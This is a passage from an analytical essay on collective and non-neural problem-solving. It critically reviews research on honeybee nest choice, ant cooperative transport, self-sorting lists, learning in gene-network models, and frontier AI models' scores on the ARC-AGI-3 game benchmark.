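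Suppose that every 90 circuits bring in one new scout who dances for the same site. Each scout for the better site then recruits 3.5 others on average, and each scout for the poorer site recruits 0.5. The better site can win even if the bees find the poorer one first and no bee visits both. For example, the poorer site might have eight scouts when the better site has one. Over four rounds of recruitment, the better site goes from 1 scout to 3.5, 12, 43 and then 150, while the poorer site goes from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and then 0.5.

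In a real swarm, the dances may recruit scouts more easily at first, so both groups grow. But the supply of uncommitted scouts is limited, and once the larger group is recruiting most of them, the smaller group loses scouts faster than it can replace them.

Seeley and his colleagues found that a swarm can take off before all its dancers agree. When they offered swarms two identical, excellent boxes, the bees regularly took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both. The swarms started preparing for flight when about 15 bees were at one box at once, which meant about 150 were visiting it in total. To test whether this quorum was the trigger, the researchers put five identical boxes side by side, which spread the scouts among them. Four swarms took 442 minutes on average to take off, compared with 196 minutes when there was only one box.

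When scouts sense a quorum, they return to the cluster, press against resting bees and vibrate, which prompts the resting bees to warm up their flight muscles. The warm-up usually takes an hour or more, long enough for most dancing for other sites to die out. If that dancing continues, the swarm takes off but can't fly away together, so it has to settle again and continue choosing.

The team also offered swarms one 40-litre box, which is a good size for a colony, and four 15-litre boxes. The scouts never found the large box first, but the swarms chose it in four of five trials. In the other trial, the two scouts that found it didn't dance, so the rest of the swarm overlooked it.

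Simulations suggest that natural selection has tuned the process. With a smaller quorum, simulated swarms decided faster but made more mistakes. When dances faded too slowly, quorums often formed at two sites at once. Swarms balanced speed and accuracy best when the quorum was 15 to 20 bees and dances shortened by 15 to 20 circuits per visit, which is close to what real bees do.

### Stop signals

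Scouts also interfere with their rivals, as Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011) showed in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*. A scout follows a dancer for about three circuits, butts the dancer with her head and gives a vibration lasting about a fifth of a second. She mostly gives this stop signal to bees dancing for a different site from her own. A dancer who receives several gives up her site and can be recruited again.

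Stop signals help when two sites are equally good and the swarm might otherwise remain divided. *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* (Pais, Hogan and colleagues, 2013) models this process. In the model, signals between the two groups of scouts remove the same number from each, which is a larger share of the smaller group. The larger group then recruits more of the freed scouts, so a small chance lead can grow until the swarm settles on one site.

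The bees break the deadlock only if they use stop signals often enough. If both sites have the same value v, with v greater than 1, the rate of stop signals must exceed 4v³/(v² − 1)². This threshold is about 3.6 for two poor sites with a value of 2, but only about 0.9 for two good sites with a value of 5. A swarm with a rate of 2 would therefore pick one of the good sites at random but remain undecided between the poor ones, which leaves some scouts free to find something better. If they found nothing, the swarm could settle for a poor site by gradually increasing its rate of stop signals. Pais and colleagues propose this strategy but don't report seeing swarms use it.

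### Swarms and brains

When a monkey decides whether to look left or right, the neurons that favour each direction fire faster as evidence for that direction builds up, and the two groups inhibit each other. The eyes move when one group reaches a threshold. In a swarm, the number of scouts at a site corresponds to the rate of firing, stop signals correspond to the inhibition and the quorum corresponds to the threshold. The University of Bristol's *House-hunting honey bees shed light* quotes a description of this similarity as an "astonishing convergence" between "a brain built of neurons and a swarm built of bees".

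The brain and the swarm seem to reach a decision through the same steps, although one uses neurons and the other uses whole insects. This makes the comparison a better example of multiple realisation than saying that a bacterium and a chess program both "solve problems". But it concerns only one kind of decision, so it doesn't show that a swarm is as intelligent as a monkey. Pais and colleagues also compared their swarm model with the drift-diffusion model, which adds up noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough and achieves the best possible compromise between speed and accuracy. With the settings they examined, the swarm model's compromise was similar but not the best possible.

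Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, asked whether swarms also obey laws that psychologists found in human perception. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference someone can detect is a constant fraction of the amount. A person who can just distinguish 100 grams from 110 should need a difference of about 100 grams to distinguish weights of around a kilogram. In a computer model of nest choice, the smallest difference in quality that the swarm could reliably detect grew in proportion to the sites' average quality, and smaller swarms needed larger differences.

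The modelled swarm also chose faster when the sites were better and more slowly when there were more of them, as people do in many reaction-time tests. But people's reaction times typically grow with the logarithm of the number of options, whereas the swarm's decision time grew exponentially. Reina and colleagues count this as agreement with the human law because they allow the amount of information to grow exponentially too, which makes the law much easier to satisfy.

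All these results are predictions about bees, not observations. Reina and colleagues knew of only one earlier test of Weber's law in whole colonies, which used rock ants and found no evidence that they follow the law. They suggest that the ants may differ from bees because an ant colony that splits between two nests can reunite later, so it has less need to choose well the first time.

### Ants and people with the same puzzle

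A group's intelligence is hard to compare with that of its members because they usually face different problems. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* (2025) recommends puzzles that experimenters can make in different sizes, so that individuals and groups can attempt the same task. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) used one in which participants carry a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow openings. Only an indirect series of turns gets the load through, because the obvious move, pushing the long end of the T into the first opening, doesn't work.

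The ants in the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) were longhorn crazy ants, about 3 millimetres long, which mistook the load for food and tried to carry it to their nest. They worked alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26, and their loads and chambers were larger but had the same proportions. Some human groups could talk, but others weren't allowed to speak or gesture and wore surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their faces. These groups had to communicate mainly by pulling on the load, as the ants did.

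According to Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, very few single ants solved the puzzle, small groups solved it about half the time, and large groups always did, given enough attempts. People did better than ants on average. About 60% of people working alone solved it in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with about 75% of groups that could talk and 17% of groups that couldn't. The best ant groups did better than the worst human groups.

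Dreyer and colleagues explain the ants' improvement with a simple model. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then tends to pull in whatever direction the load is already moving. In a small group, each newcomer can change the load's direction, so it wanders and gets trapped in dead ends. In a large group, one newcomer makes little difference, so the load keeps moving in the same direction. When it meets a wall, it slides along it until it reaches an opening.

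The group therefore has a short-term memory that its members lack. Each ant only has to feel which way the load is moving now, but the agreement between their pulls preserves its earlier direction. This memory is very limited. A rolling ball also keeps its direction, but the ants do so by responding to one another rather than through momentum, and this helps them solve the puzzle. The Weizmann Institute goes too far in describing the groups as acting in a "calculated and strategic manner", because simulated ants following this simple rule perform much like real ones.

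People who couldn't communicate also followed the direction in which most of the first pullers moved the load, so they tried the most obvious moves first, which were wrong in this puzzle. Groups that could talk spent time discussing their next move, but the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that they performed about as well as their average member, not their best one. The comparison between silent groups and ants is also uneven, because these ants normally cooperate by pulling without speaking, while not being allowed to communicate was strange for the people.

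### When colonies get stuck

The persistence that helps a large group of ants get through the T-shaped puzzle can also trap the group. *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals* reports an experiment in which crazy ants carried rings towards a U-shaped barrier, the kind of trap Reid used for slime moulds. Ants carrying a ring with a 1-centimetre radius got past it. A ring with a 4-centimetre radius had room for more than 100 ants, which followed one another's movement so closely that they couldn't get out.

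When ants carrying a load together can't continue straight towards the nest, they often swing it from side to side until they get round the obstacle. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) found that this movement came from the conflict between forces on the load, and that averaging the efforts of ants that all knew the way couldn't explain it. The group can therefore get round some barriers, though not all, by a detour that its members did not plan.

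Army ants that lose the main trail may follow one another in a circle until they die of exhaustion. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described one of these "ant mills" that was about 370 metres around and took each ant two and a half hours to complete. Each ant follows the one in front, which normally keeps the army together but keeps the ants circling once their line has closed into a loop.

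Colonies can also make worse choices than single ants. *Temnothorax* ants choose nests much as bees do, with scouts recruiting others until one site has a quorum. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments in which colonies did better than lone ants when two nests were hard to tell apart, but worse when the difference was obvious. A few early mistakes can bring so many recruits to the worse nest that the colony commits to it. Lone ants avoid this partly because they can compare sites directly, as *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* found. According to National Geographic's *Madness of Crowds*, colonies put less effort into comparing.

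Adding a decoy, an option that should not affect the choice between the others, can make a lone ant choose irrationally, but colonies resist this effect. Sasaki and Pratt (2012), in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, also found that colonies handle a large number of options better than lone ants do. A colony can divide the options among its scouts, so no single ant has to keep track of them all.

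### Is the colony the problem-solver?

Pilgrim and colleagues explain such differences by comparing the resources of groups and individuals. A group receives more information from its surroundings, and it can store information both in its members and in the relations between them. Ten scouts that can each support either of two nest sites have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of support. The proportion of scouts supporting each site can represent how uncertain the colony is, even if every scout is committed to one site. If the scouts' errors are independent, averaging ten scouts' judgements reduces the variance to a tenth of a single scout's.

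But a group can have these resources without using them well. Ten strangers at a bus stop can also hold 1,024 combinations of opinion on a yes-or-no question. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that members have to coordinate and cooperate before the extra resources become useful. They leave open whether a group's methods would still work if its circumstances changed, which matters most for flexible problem-solving.

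Before crediting a colony with solving a problem, an experimenter has to rule out simpler explanations. *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017) distinguishes between colonies that amplify what an informed insect already knows and those whose solution arises from interactions between insects. One test is to give lone insects the same problem and combine their answers by a vote. If the vote does as well as the colony, the interactions have added little. Another test is to remove one well-informed insect and see whether the colony then fails, which would suggest that the solution depended largely on her.

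The ants with the T-shaped load pass the first test, because lone ants hardly ever solve the puzzle and a vote among them would have few solutions to count. An experimenter could test the honeybees by catching every scout that visits a second box. If the swarm still chose the best box, it would not need any bee to compare boxes. If its choices became much worse, the few scouts that visit several sites would matter more than the standard account suggests. *Temnothorax* colonies probably don't need individual ants to compare sites, since *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* showed that their choices could result from each ant accepting or rejecting a site by a fixed standard.

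A study of crazy ants clearing a path is harder to interpret. Experimenters filled a corridor with beads that single ants could walk past but that blocked a large piece of food. The ants removed most of the beads, and the food typically got through in about 182 seconds, compared with 13 seconds in an empty corridor. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* attributes the clearing to a goal of the group, because the ants cleared the way towards the nest before the load arrived. But each ant might only be following an inherited rule to remove small objects near a trail when others are carrying food. Experimenters could test whether the colony can do more by using an obstacle that the ants have to push aside or go around instead of picking up.

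The credit can also be shared between the colony and one of its members. In *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, Ofer Feinerman, who led the research on the T-shaped load, told CORDIS that moving together helps ants get a load over rocks but would leave them stuck in dead ends. An ant that knows the way to the nest can then take hold and pull the load free, and the others then follow her.

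## Very simple algorithms: self-sorting lists and gene-network models

Ants and cells may have undiscovered abilities, so an experimenter who explains a colony or a tissue by a few simple rules can't be sure that nothing else is at work. A short computer program leaves much less room for doubt because a programmer wrote every step, whereas large AI models get most of their behaviour from training. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) looked for problem-solving in three well-known programs for sorting numbers.

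They chose sorting because the parts of a body are also arranged in order. A tadpole's organs lie in a fixed sequence from head to tail, and displaced organs can return to their places. In the model, each number stands for a cell, and its value determines where along the body the cell belongs.

### How a list sorts itself

In an ordinary sorting program, one controller sees the whole list and moves the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each of 100 numbers its own copy of a rule and ran all the copies at once. They adapted three standard rules:

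- **Bubble:** a number swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller.
- **Insertion:** a number swaps with a larger left neighbour, but only once all the numbers to its left are in order.
- **Selection:** a number aims for a particular position, which at first is the far left. If the number there is larger, the two swap, however far apart they are. If it is smaller, the first number aims one place further right.

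All three rules sorted the list completely. Distributed bubble and insertion sort needed about as many swaps as the central versions, and fewer total steps if comparisons count as well as swaps. Distributed selection sort needed 11 times as many swaps as the central version.

The team then damaged the list by freezing up to three numbers. A movable frozen number never starts a swap, but other numbers can swap with it. An immovable one stays where it is. An error is a number smaller than the one before it. On these damaged lists, each distributed version finished with fewer errors than its central counterpart. The table gives the average number of errors over 100 runs for two of the distributed rules.

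| Frozen numbers | Bubble, movable | Selection, movable | Bubble, immovable | Selection, immovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

A single frozen number that could still be moved did not harm bubble sort, because its neighbours could push it into place. Numbers can't get past an immovable one under the bubble rule, because they swap only with their neighbours. Suppose the number 50 is stuck in the middle of a list from 1 to 100. Each half sorts itself separately, so the left half ends with a number close to 100 and the right half begins with one close to 1. That makes two errors, one on each side of the 50, and the average in the study was 1.91. Under the selection rule, numbers can jump over the frozen one, so the rest of the list ends up in order and only the frozen number is out of place, which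 makes one error.

The advantage over central programs is real but not very surprising. The central programs are written as if every swap will succeed, and a programmer who expected broken items could write a controller that worked around them. With 100 copies of a rule, a failure in one copy doesn't stop the other 99. This is a good reason to distribute control, but it isn't obviously a sign of intelligence.

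### Does the list take detours?

Zhang and colleagues' bolder claim is that the lists take detours, as the dog must at the fence. They tracked "sortedness", the percentage of numbers larger than the number before them. When sortedness fell and then rose, they calculated a "delayed gratification" score by subtracting the fall from the rise and dividing the result by the fall. A fall of 5 points followed by a rise of 6.2 would give a score of 0.24.

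That was the average score for distributed bubble sort with no frozen numbers. It rose to 0.29 with one frozen number, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. Insertion sort's score rose from 1.10 to 1.19, and selection sort's showed no clear trend. A list that wandered at random would also move backwards sometimes, but Zhang and colleagues argue that freezing some numbers should not make it do so more often. They conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack in response to obstacles, although the rules contain no randomness and no step that checks whether a move has helped.

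The score compares each fall with the gain that follows, so it doesn't measure how much a list backtracks. An increase from 0.24 to 0.37 means the gains went from 1.24 to 1.37 times the size of the falls, which could happen even if the falls became rarer or smaller.

A list of four numbers shows a more basic problem. In the list 3, 4, 1, 2, only the 1 is smaller than the number before it. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 3, 1, 4, 2, in which both the 1 and the 2 are smaller than the number before them, so the list is now less sorted by the study's measure.

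Another measure counts every pair that is in the wrong order, including pairs that aren't neighbours. The original list has four: 3 and 1, 3 and 2, 4 and 1, and 4 and 2. The swap puts 4 and 1 in the right order and leaves the other three pairs unchanged, so by this measure the list is closer to being sorted.

The same is true of every swap under the bubble and insertion rules. When two neighbours swap because the larger one is on the left, their order becomes correct, and neither changes its order relative to any other number. Each swap therefore removes exactly one out-of-order pair, whether or not the list contains frozen numbers. The study's figures are consistent with this. A list of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, and in a random list about half of them, 2,475, are out of order. Distributed bubble sort took 2,449 swaps on average, and insertion sort took 2,483. A selection swap can't increase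 the number of out-of-order pairs either, because it moves a smaller number to the left of a larger one.

By this count, the lists never move further from sorted order. But a defender of the study could reply that the dog never moves further from its goal either, if distance is measured along the path it walks around the fence. The dog's route counts as a detour because an animal that always reduced its straight-line distance to the goal would get stuck at the fence. So the useful question about a list is whether it gets past an obstacle that would stop a simpler sorter.

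Bubble sort can't move numbers past an immovable one, so those on the wrong side stay there, like iron filings pressed against a card. Selection sort can, but only because its rule allowed long-distance swaps from the start. It is also the only rule whose delayed gratification didn't clearly increase with the number of frozen numbers. The evidence that the lists tolerate damage holds up under this check, because it depends on where they finish, but the evidence for detours mostly does not hold up.

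*Truth Bubbles*, a programmer's notebook that informally extends the study, gives another reason for caution. It applies the same approach to radix sort, which orders numbers by their last digit, then by the digit before it, and so on. It reports delayed gratification of 80–100% on lists of 16 items and warns that such results need careful interpretation. Radix sort can temporarily reverse a list that is already in order. Sorting 12, 21, 30 by the last digit gives 30, 21, 12, and sorting that by the first digit restores the original order. The list moves far out of order before it is sorted again, but there is no obstacle to get around, and the program follows the same steps with any list.

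### Why like clusters with like

Each number followed its own rule, so Zhang and colleagues could mix rules in one list. The rules included no way to detect which rule a number or its neighbours followed. Every mixture still sorted the list completely, and each mixture of two rules took more swaps than one of those rules used alone and fewer than the other.

The team then measured how often neighbours followed the same rule. In a list with two rules, about half should match by chance. During sorting, the proportion peaked at 0.72 for bubble and selection, 0.65 for bubble and insertion, and 0.69 for selection and insertion. In control lists, where the two labels stood for the same rule, the peaks were 0.65, 0.61 and 0.57. The controls presumably peaked above a half because the proportion fluctuates and the peak is its highest value. The differences come to about 7, 4 and 12 extra matching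 pairs among the 99 pairs of neighbours. By the end of sorting, the clusters had disappeared, because a number's final position depends only on its value.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because some rules are faster than others. Selection sort on its own finished in about 1,100 swaps, less than half as many as the other two. Numbers following the selection rule would reach their places first and be near one another until the slower numbers arrived and separated them.

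To test this idea, the team used lists in which each value from 1 to 10 appeared ten times. Numbers with equal values can finish in any order, so clusters can last. The two mixtures that included selection remained clustered to the end, at 0.65 and 0.70. In the mixture of bubble and insertion, whose speeds are similar, clustering peaked early and then declined. This fits the explanation fairly well. (The paper describes the final values as higher than the peaks in lists without repeats, but for bubble and selection the earlier peak was 0.72.)

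Differences in speed could explain the clustering, just as marathon runners end up among others of similar speed without looking for them. The paper instead describes numbers with the same rule as if they had "a strong affinity for each other", and suggests that clustering aims for a particular value, such as 0.69. Showing that clustering was a goal in the control sense would require scattering the clusters halfway through and seeing whether they formed again, though differences in speed might recreate them anyway. A better test of the speed explanation would be to let selection numbers act less often, until they were no faster than the others. If clustering disappeared, speed would be enough to explain it.

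The mixed lists led Zhang and colleagues to predict what would happen if experimenters combined stem cells from two flatworm species with different head shapes. The worm might grow one species' head shape, grow something in between, or never stop remodelling itself. They predicted that it would form islands of tissue, each with the identity of one species, even if the two kinds of cell did not differ in the surface molecules that make cells stick together. This prediction is useful because it could turn out to be wrong. The lists with repeated values, where clusters lasted, are the closer model because many body cells share the same position and type.

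The team also tried lists in which two rules sorted in opposite directions. These lists settled into a stable compromise, in which bubble sort had more influence than selection sort, and selection sort more than insertion sort. A worm made from the cells of two species might likewise settle between its two target shapes, but the model doesn't show which cells would have more influence.

### Is it still the same algorithm?

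Levin has presented the results to large audiences as a discovery about programs that people thought they understood. In the podcast episode *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3* (2026), Brett Hall disputes Levin's claim that nobody had seen this behaviour because "no one ever bothered to look". In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, the forum user vladiim credits Hall and explains the objection. A classical sorting program has one controller, but once each number controls its own moves, the program becomes a group of interacting agents, and researchers have known for decades that such groups produce unexpected patterns. In John Conway's Game of Life (1970), for example, squares on a grid turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on, and some patterns move across the grid although none of the rules specifies movement.

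The objection can be judged on its merits, although a podcast and a forum post are weaker sources than a replication or a critique by specialists. It is right about clustering. A classical bubble sort has only one rule, so it has nothing to cluster, and computer scientists did not miss anything in decades of studying it. The objection is weaker on delayed gratification, because the centrally controlled versions of bubble and insertion sort also scored higher when the list contained frozen numbers. Freezing the numbers, rather than distributing control, was the important change for that result.

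Zhang and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They write that "there is no magic here" and that everything the lists do follows from their rules. They accept that simple rules often produce surprising patterns, but they distinguish static patterns, such as fractals, from behaviour that reaches a goal despite interference. They also argue that explaining a behaviour afterwards isn't enough, and that engineers need ways to predict what a new collective will do before they build it.

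That is a reasonable aim, and the distinction applies to sorting, since the list can reach its end state from any starting order, sometimes despite damage. It doesn't apply to clustering, which is a by-product like those seen in the Game of Life. The lists therefore have a goal in the control sense, as a torpedo does, but the study gives little reason to think they are more intelligent than that. Replication would be easy compared with the flatworm work because the team has published its code. It would also be valuable because Goldstein is affiliated with Astonishing Labs, which sponsors research in Levin's laboratory.

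### How a fixed network could learn

Levin's laboratory has made a similar argument about the networks of genes inside cells. A gene's protein can increase or reduce the activity of other genes, and biologists model such a network with equations for how fast the amount of each substance changes. Because the equations stay the same throughout a simulation, the network can learn only by settling into a different state, whereas a brain learns largely by changing the strength of its connections.

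For example, suppose that heat makes a cell produce stress proteins, but a certain sugar doesn't. Suppose also that heat and sugar together start the production of protein M, which then keeps its own gene switched on, and that M and sugar together trigger the stress proteins. After the cell has been exposed to heat and sugar together, M remains, so sugar without heat now produces the stress response. The cell has learned to respond to sugar as Pavlov's dogs learned to respond to a bell, although the connections in its gene network haven't changed.

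*Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* points out that chemical reactions could in principle carry out any computation, including that of a neural network. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* compares the general stress response of *E. coli* to an animal's response to food or pain, and proposes a model in which a gene network learns associations. It is still uncertain whether evolved gene networks can learn associations too.

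### Testing gene networks for conditioning

In 2021 Biswas and colleagues tested models in which each gene was either on or off. *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models* (Biswas, Clawson and Levin, 2022) covers 35 published models in which amounts vary continuously. These models represent networks of genes, proteins or other molecules, from organisms as different as bacteria and mammals.

For each network, they tried every choice of three components. One was the unconditioned stimulus, which plays the part of the food in Pavlov's experiment. Another was the neutral stimulus, which plays the part of the bell, and the third was the response. In a network with ten components, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to assign these roles. The test for associative learning had three steps:

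1. Check that the unconditioned stimulus changes the response and that the neutral stimulus doesn't. A change meant that the response at least doubled or fell by at least half.
2. Stimulate both together, by holding each at 100 times its normal maximum or a hundredth of its normal minimum.
3. Stimulate the neutral component alone and see whether it now changes the response.

The team also tested for four other kinds of memory. In the simplest, the response stays changed after the unconditioned stimulus has stopped. In "pairing memory", the response stays changed after both stimuli have occurred together. In "transfer memory", the unconditioned stimulus alone makes the neutral one effective. "Consolidation memory" is associative memory that appears only after a delay.

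Of the 35 networks, 31 showed at least one kind of memory, and three of the four that didn't had fewer than four components. Not all 31 can be conditioned, because the count includes simpler kinds of memory. Thirty networks had the simplest kind, which an ordinary light switch also has. Biswas and colleagues suggest that feedback loops may explain such simple memories. The success rate also reflects a wide search, because a network counts as having memory if even one of hundreds of combinations works. This is a good way to learn what a network could do, but a cell might never encounter that combination of stimuli.

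The definition of associative memory is weaker than the one psychologists use, because the three-step test has no unpaired control. A network could pass it because of one strong stimulus alone. The test for transfer memory partly fills this gap by identifying networks that don't need the stimuli to occur together. A full control would be very easy to add in a simulation.

Many of the memories were fairly robust. About half of the models kept the same number of memories when the team used weaker training stimuli, and random noise increased the total number of memories by about 20%. But in 12 of the 30 networks with the simplest memory, more than half of the memories had faded after long delays, and eight of the networks lost them all.

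When the team trained a second association after the first, every network lost both. An animal, by contrast, can learn that a bell means food and then that a light means a shock without forgetting about the bell. Two of the biological networks did keep both associations, in some combinations, when the team trained both at the same time.

Biswas and colleagues also looked for habituation, which they modelled as a response that shrank by a factor of at least 1.5 with each of six successive stimulations. They could test 27 of the models and found at least one example in each. In 17 of these models, stimulating a third component sometimes restored the response. They hope this could suggest ways to stop a drug from losing its effect, without changing any genes.

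### Comparison with random networks

Biswas and colleagues generated 500 random networks to test whether any network of this kind would show memory. Each had ten components, which was the average for the biological networks, and its connections followed a similar pattern. Most kinds of memory were more common in the biological networks and persisted better there when the researchers added or removed connections. The researchers suggest that evolution may have favoured networks with memory.

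The comparison is worthwhile, but it can't isolate the effect of evolution. The biological models used equations for specific chemical reactions, and some included proteins and other substances as well as genes. The random networks all used the same general equation for gene activity, with randomly chosen strengths. Although the two sets of networks had similar connections, memory might depend on the type of equation. The biological models may not be typical of cells either, since researchers tend to publish models of circuits that do something interesting, such as keeping time or switching between states. A fairer comparison would keep each biological model's equations and randomise only the strengths of its reactions.

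Random networks were also better at one of the harder tasks, keeping two associations trained at the same time. About half of them kept both, compared with only two of the biological networks. Biswas and colleagues suggest that evolution may have specialised the biological networks for their normal functions and left less capacity for anything else. That is possible, but if evolution can explain both why biological networks have more memory and why they have less, the explanation is hard to test.

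### From models to living cells

Biswas and colleagues say the most important limitation of their study is the lack of tests in living cells. A published model includes only a small part of a cell's chemistry, and the rest might erase a memory or prevent it from forming. The training stimuli are also extreme. A simulation can hold a protein at 100 times its normal maximum, but a real cell might not survive that. Weaker stimuli often worked in the models, though the weakest the team tried was still ten times the baseline.

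Biologists have built gene circuits that store a simple memory. *Synthetic biology routes to bio-artificial intelligence* describes a toggle switch made of two genes, each of which produces a protein that turns the other off. A brief signal can switch the circuit from one state to the other, and it stays there after the signal ends. This confirms that gene activity can keep a record of a past event without any change in the circuit's connections. But engineers designed the switch to do this, so it doesn't show that natural networks can learn an association.

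A 2024 preprint from Levin's laboratory by Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin, later published in a journal, reports that conditioning a gene-network model increases its "integrative causal emergence", roughly the extent to which the network as a whole has effects that its separate parts don't account for. This measure could be useful for describing how a model changes during training, but the result can't show that the same change happens in a cell.

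The laboratory has also begun work on training living cells. Its 2026 preprints include one on an automated platform for training mammalian cells and another on memory in a synthetic living construct. To confirm the predictions of a particular network model, experimenters would need to choose the three components the model identifies and apply the two stimuli to living cells, together in one group and separately in another. If only the first group later responded to the neutral stimulus, they could block the feedback loop that holds the memory in the model. This should remove the learned response but not the cells' normal response to the unconditioned stimulus.

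## Trained AI systems

A large AI model, unlike a sorting program, solves problems by steps that nobody wrote. It is a network of simple units joined by billions of connections, whose strengths are called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting text, and then at tasks that a computer can score. After that, the weights usually stay fixed.

Models of this kind are the strongest case for intelligence in a non-living material, because they solve far harder problems than any that a cell or a list of numbers has solved. They are also easy to overrate, since a model has processed so much human writing that it may answer a difficult question correctly just because the answer was already in that writing.

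### Why unfamiliar problems matter more

Exam results are some evidence of a student's intelligence because the student has read only a limited number of books and has to work out the rest. They are much weaker evidence for a model that may have seen the same questions in training. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two chess players start with the same knowledge and become equally good, but one needs 200 games and the other needs 20 million, the first is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

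This definition addresses a weakness in tests of flexible problem-solving. A system with a stored answer for every obstacle in a test would pass it. The same doubt arose about the flatworms in barium, which may have inherited a defence against similar substances. Success on an unfamiliar problem is less likely to come from a stored or inherited answer.

But keeping problems unfamiliar is difficult. Chollet's original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 on puzzles of this type. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention colours, but the model's written reasoning used the puzzles' colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. Gemini's training data evidently included such puzzles.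 The Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that AI companies have trained their models on so many similar puzzles, deliberately or not, that the models need to adapt much less to solve new ones.

### Games without instructions

The Foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, collisions and symmetry. The first level is easy and introduces the game, while later levels combine several mechanisms. Beyond the first level, pressing keys at random should succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts.

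The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with the median among people who finished it. The Foundation divides the human count by the player's and squares the result, so a model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that matched people on the first level and then got stuck would score 1/15, or about 7%.

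No leading model reached even 1% in March. People could solve every game, in the sense that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed all its levels. (This doesn't mean that a typical person could complete them all.)

Scores then rose very quickly. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize ran its successor in two setups and gives a score for each in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the same model on the standard setup. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*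 gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

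In a separate test, Astra could also write and run its own code. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra started with a program for finding its way through, added rules for combat and then a model of how the patrols moved, and compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen. This is close to what James meant by intelligence, since Astra changed its means with each new obstacle.

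The format had been public for almost six months by September, so Astra's training could have included many similar games. It is unlikely to have memorised the solutions, because the scored games are private and mostly use different mechanisms from the public ones. People who grew up with video games have also had practice. Recall alone would not explain the result, but Astra's possible practice makes it weaker evidence of learning from scratch than it first appears.

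Efficiency also depends on which resource one counts. The Foundation chose to count actions, partly to allow comparison between people and machines. If we count money instead, people are still much more efficient. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the Foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Where the problem-solving happens

GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both setups, so the 37-point difference must come from the software around the model, which engineers call a harness. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the record when it grows too long. Neither setup includes information about how a particular game works.

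The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is too sceptical in its title. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the Foundation defines as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person can.) The adapted setup supplies memory, but the reasoning it preserves is the model's own. People in the Foundation's tests could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so in this respect the adapted setup is closer than the standard one to the conditions under which people were tested.

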